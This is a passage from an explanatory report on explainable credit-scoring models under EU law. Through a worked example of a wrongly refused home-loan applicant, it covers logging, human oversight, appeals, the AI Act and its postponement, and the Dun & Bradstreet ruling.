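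The lender can run a small pilot to see what is realistic in tests with people. The lender's specification requires officers to catch at least eight of ten wrong inputs. That target looks ambitious, since participants in the car experiment rejected only about 40% of wrong advice, although officers have source documents to check. If officers catch only half of the errors in the pilot, lowering the target would not help the applicants affected by the errors they miss. The lender would do better to add another safeguard, such as a program that compares each input with its source document.

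The lender also has to allow for chance. Under its specification, the refusal letter passes if at least 24 of 30 test readers (80%) find a planted mistake and say how to dispute it. With so few readers, a score of 24 means the true share among all applicants could be from about 63% to 90%. A letter that only 70% of applicants could use would still pass about 16% of the time. To be reasonably sure that at least 80% of applicants can use the letter, the lender should require at least 28 of 30. A letter that exactly 80% of applicants could use would reach that mark only about 4% of the time.

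A strict pass mark will also fail some good letters, so a middle range is useful. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claimed effect as real if it changed the model's behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as absent if the change was at most 15, and excluded cases in between. The lender could release the letter if the result is 28 or more, redesign it if the result is below 24, and otherwise test it on a larger group of new readers with a pass mark set in advance. It should also apply the marks separately to groups that may struggle with the letter, such as people who use a screen reader, and recruit enough people from each group for a reliable result.

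The head of credit systems should sign off on the pass marks before anyone sees the results. If the letter fails and the sales department wants to release it anyway, the lender has to justify accepting a lower mark through the HLEG's procedure for trade-offs.

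## Records, human oversight and redress in operation

The lender will sometimes refuse a reliable borrower even when its refusal letter passes the tests. Suppose an applicant with no arrears asks for a home loan on 2 March. She has worked for the same company for 14 months and has a payslip for each month. Last autumn the company moved its payday from the last day of the month to the first day of the next, so it paid her on 30 September and then on 1 November. The lender's program checks for one payslip in every calendar month. It finds none in October, treats this as a gap and counts only the five payslips after it. The model receives "no" for stable income and "yes" for no arrears, which gives a score of 0.3. An officer confirms the refusal on 4 March.

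Whether the applicant ever gets her loan depends on what the lender recorded, what the officer checked and who can change the result.

### Documents about the data and the model

Some records should exist before anyone applies. A datasheet describes where a data set came from, how and why it was collected, who is missing from it and what the team corrected. A model card describes one version of a model, including its purpose, test results for different groups and unsuitable uses.

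Brajovic and Huber, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation, note that such documents have become established, especially among US companies, but most schemes cover a single stage of development. Their scheme has four cards, one each for the use case, the data, model development and operation. They evaluated it on three automotive use cases.

They also interviewed companies and certification bodies about explanation methods. The companies had found the methods too unreliable for practical use. The certification bodies said the best a company could do was show it had recognised the problem, for example by applying a common attribution method. This is a weak standard, since a company can apply a method without checking its fidelity. The lender's model card should therefore include the fidelity results, the models the team rejected and the reasons for rejecting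 them.

For this applicant, the most important line in the documents would be "A month counts if it contains a payslip." A payroll clerk who read it before release might well have objected. Input rules can easily be left out of both documents because they are neither training data nor part of the model, so the lender should give them their own page.

### What to log for each decision

From the log, staff must be able to establish what the lender told the applicant and whether it was true at the time.

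| Log entry | In this case | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and their sources | 14 payslips from the applicant; a credit bureau report of 2 March | Nobody can check the inputs |
| Steps of the input rules | No payslip dated October; five months counted | Staff see "no" but not the cause |
| Inputs, score and limit | No stable income, no arrears; 0.3; 0.6 | Nobody can recompute the decision |
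| Versions | Model 4, input rules 9, letter template 6 | Staff may recompute with the wrong version |
| Explanation | The letter as sent | The lender cannot prove what it told her |
| Officer's part | Name, first view, documents opened, final decision | Nobody can tell what she checked |

The last row also lets the lender monitor its staff, so it should agree with their representatives on who may see these entries.

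The lender needs the stored letter to show what the applicant read, and the means to recompute its reasons to check that they matched the model. If the lender used a tree ensemble with an added explanation method, it would also have to store that method's settings, such as the number of samples, the random seed (the number that determines a program's "random" choices) and the comparison group. The comparison group matters because it can change the explanation for the same applicant and model. The average applicant scored 0.674 in one of the earlier examples, but would score 0.53 in the district used to test the website's rule. An applicant with a score of 0.5 is 0.174 below the first average and only 0.03 below the second.

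*The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026) reviewed 219 papers on explainability in machine learning operations, the work of building, running and updating models. It found that researchers rarely logged explanations systematically or produced anything an auditor could use. The review covers published research, so companies may do better or worse. It also notes that too much logging overwhelms a system, while too little makes faults hard to find. At 40 applications a day, the lender can log everything in the table, and privacy will limit its logging before storage does.

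European standards bodies are drafting a standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, whose wording may still change. The contents list for Part 1 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has headings on how to identify the events to log, on continually reassessing that choice, on storage and retention, and on log protection and privacy. It groups events by their use:

- analysing hazardous situations
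- indicating potential substantial modifications
- monitoring the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer to monitor its operation

The list also includes a table of traceability levels. None of the headings mentions explanations, so the lender should plan to log its letters whatever the final text requires.

The European Committee for Standardization's (CEN) *AI trustworthiness framework*, a preview of the same draft, defines some of the terms. An event can be an expected change that does not occur, such as the missing October payslip. For the purposes of the AI Act's logging rules, traceability means that an authority or the provider can reconstruct how the system was functioning and verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

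The lender's system would pass that check because the payslip rule was already in the released version. The system worked as released and still got this case wrong. Staff also need the entries on documents and rule steps to help the applicant.

For irreversible harm, the draft ties the retention period to the time it takes to identify and attribute the harm. The lender keeps its entries for three years. An applicant who loses a house because of a mistake may never get it back, and if she discovers the mistake after five years, the lender will have no record of it. But longer retention increases the privacy risk, so the lender should weigh that risk against the need for records and write down its reasons for the period it chooses.

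### Three forms of human oversight

The lender relied on its officer to catch mistakes in the score. The European Commission lists this arrangement, a human in the loop, as one of three approaches to oversight. The HLEG defines these approaches by what people can do.

| Form | What people can do | When it is feasible | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Intervene in every decision | There is time to check each case | An officer confirms or rejects each refusal |
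| Human on the loop | Intervene during design and monitor the running system | Decisions are too many or too fast to check, but someone can still repair errors | An analyst monitors the model that sorts incoming applications |
| Human in command | Oversee the system's overall activity and effects, and decide when and how to use it, if at all | Management has the information and authority it needs | The board suspends scoring for home loans |

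The HLEG accepts that having a human in the loop is often neither possible nor desirable. It adds that the less people can oversee a system, the more testing and stricter governance it needs.

The lender's 10,000 applications a year, at 12 minutes each, take 2,000 hours of officers' time, a little more than one full-time job. At the same rate, a bank with a million applications a year would need about 125 officers working 1,600 hours each. A fraud model that must block a card payment within a second leaves no time for a person to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, discussed below, recommends choosing the form of oversight according to the stakes, with a human in the loop for large amounts or vulnerable people.

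Many banks have people review only the unclear cases. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study by a German internet research institute, describes a common traffic light system. Green applications are approved, red ones are refused, and yellow ones go to a risk analyst. Most of these systems use fixed if-then rules, and some of the employees interviewed did not know whether their bank's system used rules or AI.

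A traffic light saves time by directing analysts to cases where the estimated risk is unclear, but a wrong input can produce a clear red. A score of 0.3 might well have led to a refusal that no analyst saw.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight means correcting single outputs, systemic oversight means reviewing many decisions to repair or retrain the system, and compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties. At the lender, these tasks could fall to the officer, the head of credit systems and a compliance officer. The payslip fault calls for more than one layer because an officer may see only one such file in several months, while a count of gaps by calendar month would show a peak in October.

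### Whether reviewers correct automated decisions

In 2023, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The researchers trained models on the results, then showed each professional 12 pairs of applicants and asked whom to hire or lend to. Each professional's payment depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

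Some professionals decided alone, while others received advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also told participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Without advice, they favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the gender difference but not the bias by nationality, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Even when the model clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic model's advice still shifted their decisions, despite the warning and explanations on the screen.

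In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The experiment provides less evidence about factual errors because participants had to choose between two strangers and, unlike the lender's officer, could not ask for a document or correct an input. Gaudeul and colleagues also interpreted the low rate of agreement as aversion to algorithms, whereas the concern in most other research on oversight is automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

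Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the officer did when she confirmed the refusal. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the system did not flag, such as a forged payslip. The summary also reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. If the officer's screen shows only "Stable income: no", she has to work through 14 payslips to check it. If it shows "No payslip dated October; five months counted" alongside the payslips, she can find the mistake in seconds.

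Officers may behave differently a year after release than they did in the release test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Stevenson's finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. It also recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong and making sure that overriding the system does not harm their careers. An officer who checks documents will process fewer files, so a bonus based on the number of files would penalise her for doing her job properly.

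The lender cannot judge its officers by how often they override the score. Suppose officers receive 3,000 refusals a year and 3% of these contain a wrong input. If they catch 40% of the 90 errors, they make 36 correct overrides and miss 54. If only 1.5% contain a wrong input and officers catch 80% of the 45 errors, they also make 36 correct overrides but miss only nine. The override rate is 1.2% in both cases. The lender can tell them apart only by adding fictional files with known errors to the officers' queue and counting how many they catch.

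### The draft standard on human oversight

A second draft standard, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. The full text of Part 3 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) costs at least €105.20, but DIN publishes the contents list for free. The left column below follows the headings in that list. The right column describes how the lender applies them, which may differ from what the clauses require.

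| Subject in the contents list | What the lender could build |
|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A second officer rechecks 20 random refusals a month |
| Alert-triggered intervention | A file with a single missing month goes to a senior officer |
| Continuous monitoring | The head of credit systems sees daily counts of refusals and reasons |
| Testing for automation bias | Fictional files with wrong inputs appear in the queue |
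| Support for interpreting outputs | The screen shows which months the program counted |
| Disregard | The officer decides from the documents and ignores the score |
| Override | The officer approves the loan despite a low score and records why |
| Reverse | A reviewer undoes a refusal after the letter has gone out |
| Safe state transition | Scoring stops and officers assess applications by hand |

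The lender needs both random sampling, which finds faults slowly, and alerts, which catch only faults that somebody thought of in advance. If 3% of refusals contain a wrong input, a random sample of 20 has a 46% chance of including at least one of them. After six months and 120 files, the chance is 97%. An alert for single missing months would have caught the applicant's file on the first day.

Reversing a refusal takes more preparation than overriding a score. By the time a reviewer acts, interest rates may have risen and the seller may have found another buyer. The lender has to decide during design whether to honour the original rate, and its software must be able to reopen a closed application.

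The safe state must also be realistic. If a manual assessment takes 45 minutes, 40 applications a day require 30 hours of work. Three officers working eight hours each can provide only 24 hours, so the lender must plan which applications can wait. The contents list has separate headings for the reaction timeframe, for overload and conflict, and for cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

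### When explanations go out of date

A letter that was accurate at release can become wrong even if the model loses no accuracy. Suppose retraining swaps the two middle scores of the two-input model. An applicant with only a stable income now gets 0.3 instead of 0.5, and one with only a clean record gets 0.5 instead of 0.3. Both scores are still below 0.6, so every decision stays the same.

Retraining a lender's model can change the reasons for its decisions even when the decisions stay the same. Suppose one applicant has arrears and no stable income, while another, who was approved, has a stable income and no arrears. Under the old model, the lack of a stable income accounted for 0.4 of the 0.6 difference in their scores and arrears for 0.2. Under the new model, these shares are reversed. If the lender keeps a letter template that names income as the main reason, the letter will be wrong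 from the day of the retraining, and an accuracy test will not reveal the error.

Explanations can also go out of date when the applicants change but the model does not. For example, the fidelity of the website's rule depended on who applied, so an advertising campaign aimed at students could lower that fidelity.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) studied this problem using card transactions in which the inputs had changed over time but their relationship to fraud had not. Explanations from before the change remained relevant to the retrained model's decisions but were consistently less faithful than new ones, although the gap did not grow. The paper recommends monitoring fidelity separately and treating each explanation as specific to the model that produced it.

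An average over all cases can hide changes in Shapley attributions over time. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) measured how far the attributions moved, on a scale where 0 means no change.

| | All transactions | Fraud cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 0.012 | 0.057 |
| Model retrained every month | 0.037 | 0.074 |

Attributions changed most for fraud cases, the ones investigators care about, and retraining increased the change in both columns. The figures come from one representative model on one dataset. They do not show that the attributions were wrong, because new attributions may correctly describe a new model. The lender should still monitor refused applicants separately, because it knows at once whom it refused but may take years to learn who defaults.

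Random variation makes such monitoring harder. *FMMO* (2026) rejects the local surrogate method LIME for this purpose because a change in LIME's explanations could come from its random sampling or from real drift. Exact reasons from a readable model involve no random sampling, but their monthly averages still vary with the mix of applicants.

Suppose 40% of refusal letters normally name income as the main reason. With 250 refusals a month, chance alone typically moves this share by about three percentage points. An alarm set at three points would go off in roughly one month out of three, and staff would soon ignore it, while one set at nine points would rarely go off by chance.

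| Trigger | What the lender reviews |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model, input rules or explanation method | The letters for 100 stored cases, regenerated and checked before release |
| A shift of nine points in the main reasons for refusal | The documents and input rules first, then the model |
| A change in who applies | The website's rule, the comparison group and the model's accuracy |
| Officers miss more than two of ten planted errors | The screen, the officers' training and the time they have |
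| A successful appeal | Other refusals with the same cause |

Checking the input rules before checking the model can prevent unnecessary retraining. A new model would not have helped the applicant with the October gap, because the fault was in the program that supplies the model's inputs. Retraining could even have hidden the fault. The model would have learned from other misclassified borrowers that people without a "stable income" often repay, and given that input less weight.

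*The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle*, a review of machine learning operations, mentions a method that links a drop in performance to particular inputs, so that a team can fix the cause instead of retraining by default. The review also found little research on monitoring the explanations themselves.

### From appeal to correction

On 6 March, the applicant learns from her letter that the lender counted five months of regular pay, requires twelve, and found no payslip dated October. She sees the mistake immediately and sends a bank statement showing that her October salary arrived on 1 November. "Insufficient income history" would also have accurately described the model's input, but it would not have shown her what to correct.

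The letter names the officer who confirmed the refusal and the person who handles appeals. These names matter because HIIG found that neither individuals nor institutions had a complete overview of the automated lending process. Without one responsible person, the lender could send the applicant to the credit bureau, which has no record of her payslips and would send her back. Front-desk staff could not help her either if they had no authority over clear cases, as at the banks HIIG studied.

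A second officer reviews the appeal and, like the first, reads the documents before seeing the score. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for such a reviewer: enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who can only run the model again fails the first condition. One who earns a bonus for low default rates may fail the fourth, since she has a reason to reject doubtful appeals. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm but leaves them unable to do so.

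On 10 March the reviewer counts 14 months of pay and changes the first input to "yes". The score rises to 0.8, and she approves the loan at the rate that applied on 2 March. She then reports the cause to the head of credit systems, because reversing this refusal does not fix the error for other applicants whose employers move their payday.

The head of credit systems changes the rule to count the periods for which people were paid, and adds the case to the tests for every future version. She also searches the log for refusals in which one month had no payslip and one followed in the first days of the next month, and finds 31 people. With the corrected rule, 26 of them would have got their loans, and the lender writes to offer each a new decision. If only one in ten wrongly refused applicants appealed, the lender would have heard from about three of the 26. If the log had contained only "no"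 for stable income, staff would have had to reread the payslips of everyone refused for that reason.

Some harm will remain. A few of the 26 may have lost a house or taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. The HLEG wants accessible mechanisms that ensure adequate redress, with particular attention to vulnerable people, but it does not say what counts as adequate. The lender can at least set a deadline of a few working days for appeals about home loans and decide in advance which costs it will repay.

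Research on explainable AI offers little help with this stage. The review of machine learning operations found that the work it examined included no recourse mechanisms for affected people and few explanations they could act on.

Other appeals concern the rule itself. A seasonal worker may have earned a good income for ten months of every year and never missed a payment. The program has counted her pay correctly, but the refusal may still be unreasonable. HIIG quotes a bank adviser who thought a couple on parental leave could not get a mortgage, until a colleague told him to process their application manually. The lender's reviewer needs the same freedom to make exceptions.

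Exceptions also let reviewers favour people like themselves, as Gaudeul and colleagues observed when professionals overrode the fair model. The lender should therefore record the reason for each exception and compare how often different groups receive one. If reviewers keep making exceptions for seasonal workers, the lender should change the income rule so these applicants no longer have to appeal.

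## What the AI Act and its standards have made binding

The applicant with the missing October payslip got her loan because the lender chose to write informative letters and investigate its mistakes. She would have had no claim under the Guidelines against a lender that did neither. Part of what the HLEG asked for has since become law in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

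Duties under the Act depend on what a system is for. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives the example of credit scoring that denies people a loan. AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as surgical robots, is also high-risk.

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The lender built its own model, so it has both sets of duties. A lender that buys its scoring software is normally only a deployer and depends on the vendor for much of the information it needs.

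Some automated scoring systems fall outside the Act because Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The German study of bank lending found that most traffic light systems work this way. The lender's model learned its scores from past loans, so the Act probably covers it.

### Which articles cover the key requirements

The table lists the main articles for high-risk systems. Most of them do not apply yet.

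| Key requirement | Main articles | Still voluntary or unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 (oversight built into the system), 26 (competent overseers), 27 (fundamental rights impact assessment) | How many errors the overseers must catch |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9 (risk management), 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | The level of accuracy |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 (quality of data), together with data protection law | Collecting less data than the law allows |
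| Transparency | 11 (technical documentation), 12 (logging), 13 (information for deployers), 26 (notice to affected people), 86 (explanation) | Choosing a readable model; testing whether applicants understand the letter |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 (checks for bias), 16 (accessibility) | Stakeholder participation; diverse teams; the choice of fairness measure |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None devoted to it; 27 covers harm to affected groups | Energy use; effects on society and democracy |
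| Accountability | 17 (quality management), 72 (monitoring after release), 73 (reporting serious incidents), 85 (complaints) | An independent audit; compensation beyond existing law |

In most rows, the Act requires a process but does not specify how good the result must be. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. The lender also assesses its own compliance, since biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need assessment by an outside body.

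The binding rules can leave out much of a key requirement, as they do with participation. Under Article 27, a deployer that scores people's creditworthiness must assess the system's effects on their fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe the groups likely to be affected, the harm they could suffer and the arrangements for complaints. A recital suggests involving those groups where appropriate, but the lender could complete the whole assessment without speaking to any applicants. It would then probably have missed the parental leave problem, which it learned about from interviews.

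### How the Act refers to the Guidelines

The Act mentions the Guidelines in its recitals, which explain a law's purpose but create no duties. Recital 27 restates the seven key requirements as non-binding principles. Under the recital, developers should build these principles into the design and use of AI models "when possible", and the principles should serve as a basis for codes of conduct. The recital also encourages companies, researchers, civil society and standards bodies to take them into account in voluntary best practices and standards.

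Article 95 requires the member states and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, to encourage organisations to draw up codes of conduct. One kind of code lets providers of lower-risk systems adopt the high-risk requirements voluntarily. The other is open to providers and deployers of any system, including high-risk ones, as Recital 165 confirms. It can cover elements of the Guidelines, environmental sustainability, inclusive design and stakeholder participation.

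The parts of the 2019 guidelines that legislators left out of the binding articles remain voluntary. The lender could include its applicant panel and electricity measurements in a code of conduct, but the Act gives applicants no way to enforce that code.

### The new dates

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

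Parliament approved the final text of this amendment on 16 June 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports 423 votes in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions. The Council followed on 29 June. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the entry in the EU's legal database, gives 8 July as the date of signature. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which must be a mistake because Parliament had not yet voted on the final text.

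Systems already in use get even more time. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system in service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private companies have no final deadline. If the lender releases its model in November 2027 and keeps the design unchanged, it could avoid the high-risk duties for years. Replacing the readable model with a tree ensemble would probably count as a significant change, but routine retraining might not.

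The amendment also changed some of the duties. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. A new Article 4a lets them use specially protected data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to this data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The lender does not need this exception to compare men and women, because sex is not a specially protected category, but would need it to check whether it refuses disabled applicants more often than others.

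### What Articles 13 and 86 require

Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that the deployer can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to this article, identifies the requirements that concern explanations. The instructions must describe any features of the system that help to explain its output, provide information for interpreting that output, and describe the technical measures that support human oversight.

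The first two of these points apply only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not clearly oblige a provider to build in an explanation method. A vendor could argue that a score with a good manual is enough. The instructions would help the lender's credit officers, but the applicant gets nothing from Article 13 because she is not a deployer.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements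 of the decision.

This right also covers decisions in which a person took part, so the lender cannot avoid it by having an officer confirm each refusal. This brings Article 86 close to the HLEG's idea of explainability, which includes the human decisions around a system. Article 86 is weaker in other respects, because the applicant has to ask, the deployer has no fixed deadline, and the article gives no right to a correction or a review. It also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. The Act sets no maximum fine for breaches of Article 86, so the penalty depends on national law.

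It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, and Article 111 exempts systems already in service from the Act as a whole. A court might still rule for the applicant, but she would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027.

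### Data protection law and the Dun & Bradstreet case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), some scholars saw this as only a limited right to be informed, while others saw it as a full right to an explanation, which the GDPR expressly mentions only in a recital.

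The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but the company objected that this would reveal a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, and the information it disclosed suggested that her credit was good.

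An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment because it thought the company had already told CK enough. She sued again. The second court asked an expert what the company had to disclose, and the expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company also had to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

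The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them was made and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step suffices, because most people could not follow it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result.

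According to the Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company cannot simply withhold information it considers a trade secret. The company must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The judgment goes further than the Guidelines in two ways. The Court held that complexity does not relieve a company of its duty to explain, so a lender covered by the ruling cannot rely on the HLEG's fallback for black boxes. The explanation must also describe what the company actually did, which makes fidelity a legal matter as well as a technical one. Even a clearly written letter would seem to fail if it named the wrong main reason. The Court did not set a minimum fidelity or discuss particular explanation methods.

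The lender's letters would probably meet the standard, because they include the counterfactual and identify the document behind each answer. The counterfactual alone might not be enough, since an applicant with arrears would not learn from it that the model also used her income.

### When a decision counts as automated

The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so the lender could argue that it does not apply because an officer confirms every refusal. The earlier *SCHUFA* judgment, from 2023, weakens that argument. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the Court held that a credit score from another company can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies on it decisively.

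That case involved an outside scoring company, but an applicant could make a similar argument about a score the lender calculates itself. If officers confirm 99% of refusals without opening a document, the lender would struggle to claim that they decide anything. Its log of the documents officers opened and the first views they noted would be useful evidence for either side. The lender could avoid the dispute by giving every refused applicant the explanation that a fully automated decision would require.

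Consumer credit law relies less on this distinction. Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view and have a person review the decision. Member states were due to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. The directive does not cover mortgages, so the home loan applicant could not use it. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, the GDPR is an important guide to what such an explanation must contain, because the two laws are worded similarly.

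### What a refused applicant can demand in December 2026

| Demand | Legal basis | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of her data, including the score, and correction of mistakes | GDPR, Articles 15 and 16 | Applies to every refusal |
| An explanation of how the lender used her data | GDPR, Article 15 | Applies if the decision was automated or the score was decisive |
| Human intervention, and a chance to give her view and contest the decision | GDPR, Article 22 | Same condition |
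| An explanation and review of the credit assessment | Consumer Credit Directive | Depends on national law; not for mortgages |
| Notice that a high-risk system helped to decide | AI Act, Article 26 | From 2 December 2027 |
| An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | AI Act, Article 86 | Uncertain before 2 December 2027 |
| An investigation by an authority | GDPR, Article 77; AI Act, Article 85 | She can complain to the data protection authority now; few high-risk duties under the AI Act apply yet |

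She cannot demand the loan itself, or the lender's complete formula.

A less helpful lender might have sent the applicant with the October gap a letter that said only "insufficient income history". She could then have requested a copy of her data, and the lender would normally have had a month to answer. If the copy showed five months of regular pay instead of 14, she could have asked for a correction, but by then the seller might well have found another buyer. The lender in the example gave the five-month figure in its refusal letter and approved the loan six days after the first decision. This practice is therefore more useful to her than most of the rights in the table, but it is voluntary and the lender could end it.

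### Harmonised standards

The AI Act's articles on high-risk systems are almost as general as the Guidelines, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission requests these standards, and two private bodies, CEN and its electrical engineering counterpart CENELEC, write them. The Commission lists ten areas for standards under the AI Act, including risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and quality management.

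After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it matches the law and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. This citation gives the standard legal effect, because authorities then presume that a provider that follows it complies with the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. Standards remain voluntary, but a provider that does not follow them has to demonstrate compliance another way.

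The standards are behind schedule. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. They published the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in October 2026. Parliament's timeline lists its publication but no citation in the Official Journal. Until the Commission cites it there, a provider that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption of conformity. The standards on transparency, oversight, risk and bias are still drafts.

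EN 18286 may be of limited use to the lender. If the lender is a regulated bank, complying with the governance rules for banks counts under the Act as fulfilling most of the quality management duty. Other companies cannot simply use ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management. The European Commission rejected it for this purpose because its concept of risk and its aim differ from those of the Act.

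For an explainable system, the most relevant draft is prEN 18229-2 on transparency. The Commission requested a standard on transparency and information for users of AI systems, covering Article 13 but not Article 86. The finished standard could therefore help a vendor write instructions for credit officers, but it is unlikely to settle what a refusal letter must contain or how many applicants have to understand it. The lender will still need its own acceptance criteria, although DIN SPEC 91528 can help it list the letter's content.

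### Arguments about the delay

The main argument for postponement is that the standards were missing. In the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council argue that companies lacked technical guidance, that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities, and that keeping the original date would have significantly raised the cost of compliance. The argument about standards is reasonable for requirements such as accuracy and robustness. A provider that guessed in 2026 what "appropriate" accuracy meant might have had to redo its tests and documents a year later.

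The argument is much weaker for the deployers' duties in Articles 26 and 27, which the amendment also postponed. The Commission did not ask for standards on these articles. A lender can notify an applicant that a high-risk system helped to assess her by adding one sentence to its letter. At 3,000 refusals a year, the 16-month delay means that about 4,000 refused applicants will have no right to this notice.

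Finance Watch, an advocacy group critical of the delay, has made a similar point about loans. According to Machine Herald (2026), a news site with machine-written articles, the group warned that someone refused a loan by a biased model might have no recourse and never learn what the decision was based on. The same article reports that 127 civil society organisations, trade unions and other groups urged the Commission to abandon the whole amendment. The warning about recourse is exaggerated, because data protection, consumer credit and discrimination law still apply. But the missing notice matters, because an applicant can hardly use these laws if she doesn't know that a model scored her.

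By contrast, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding for high-risk systems and the amendment largely cosmetic, since it gains time without solving the underlying problems. She is right that postponing a vague duty does not make it clearer.

Whether the extra time helps depends on how soon the remaining standards are ready. The first took 41 months from request to publication, and the others have about a year left if providers are to use them in December 2027. The Commission also has to review each one before citing it. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that it was not planning to write its own specifications at that stage but could issue guidance to fill the gaps. If neither the standards nor the guidance is ready in time, companies can make the same case for another delay. The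 lender should therefore prepare from the text of the Act, which it must satisfy in any case.

### The complaint about the standards committee

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had opened that inquiry in September 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, had complained about how CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate the committee and that the public should know whom the experts work for because their standards will have legal effect. It asked the Commission to require published affiliations, declarations of interests, minutes and working documents, and a more balanced membership.

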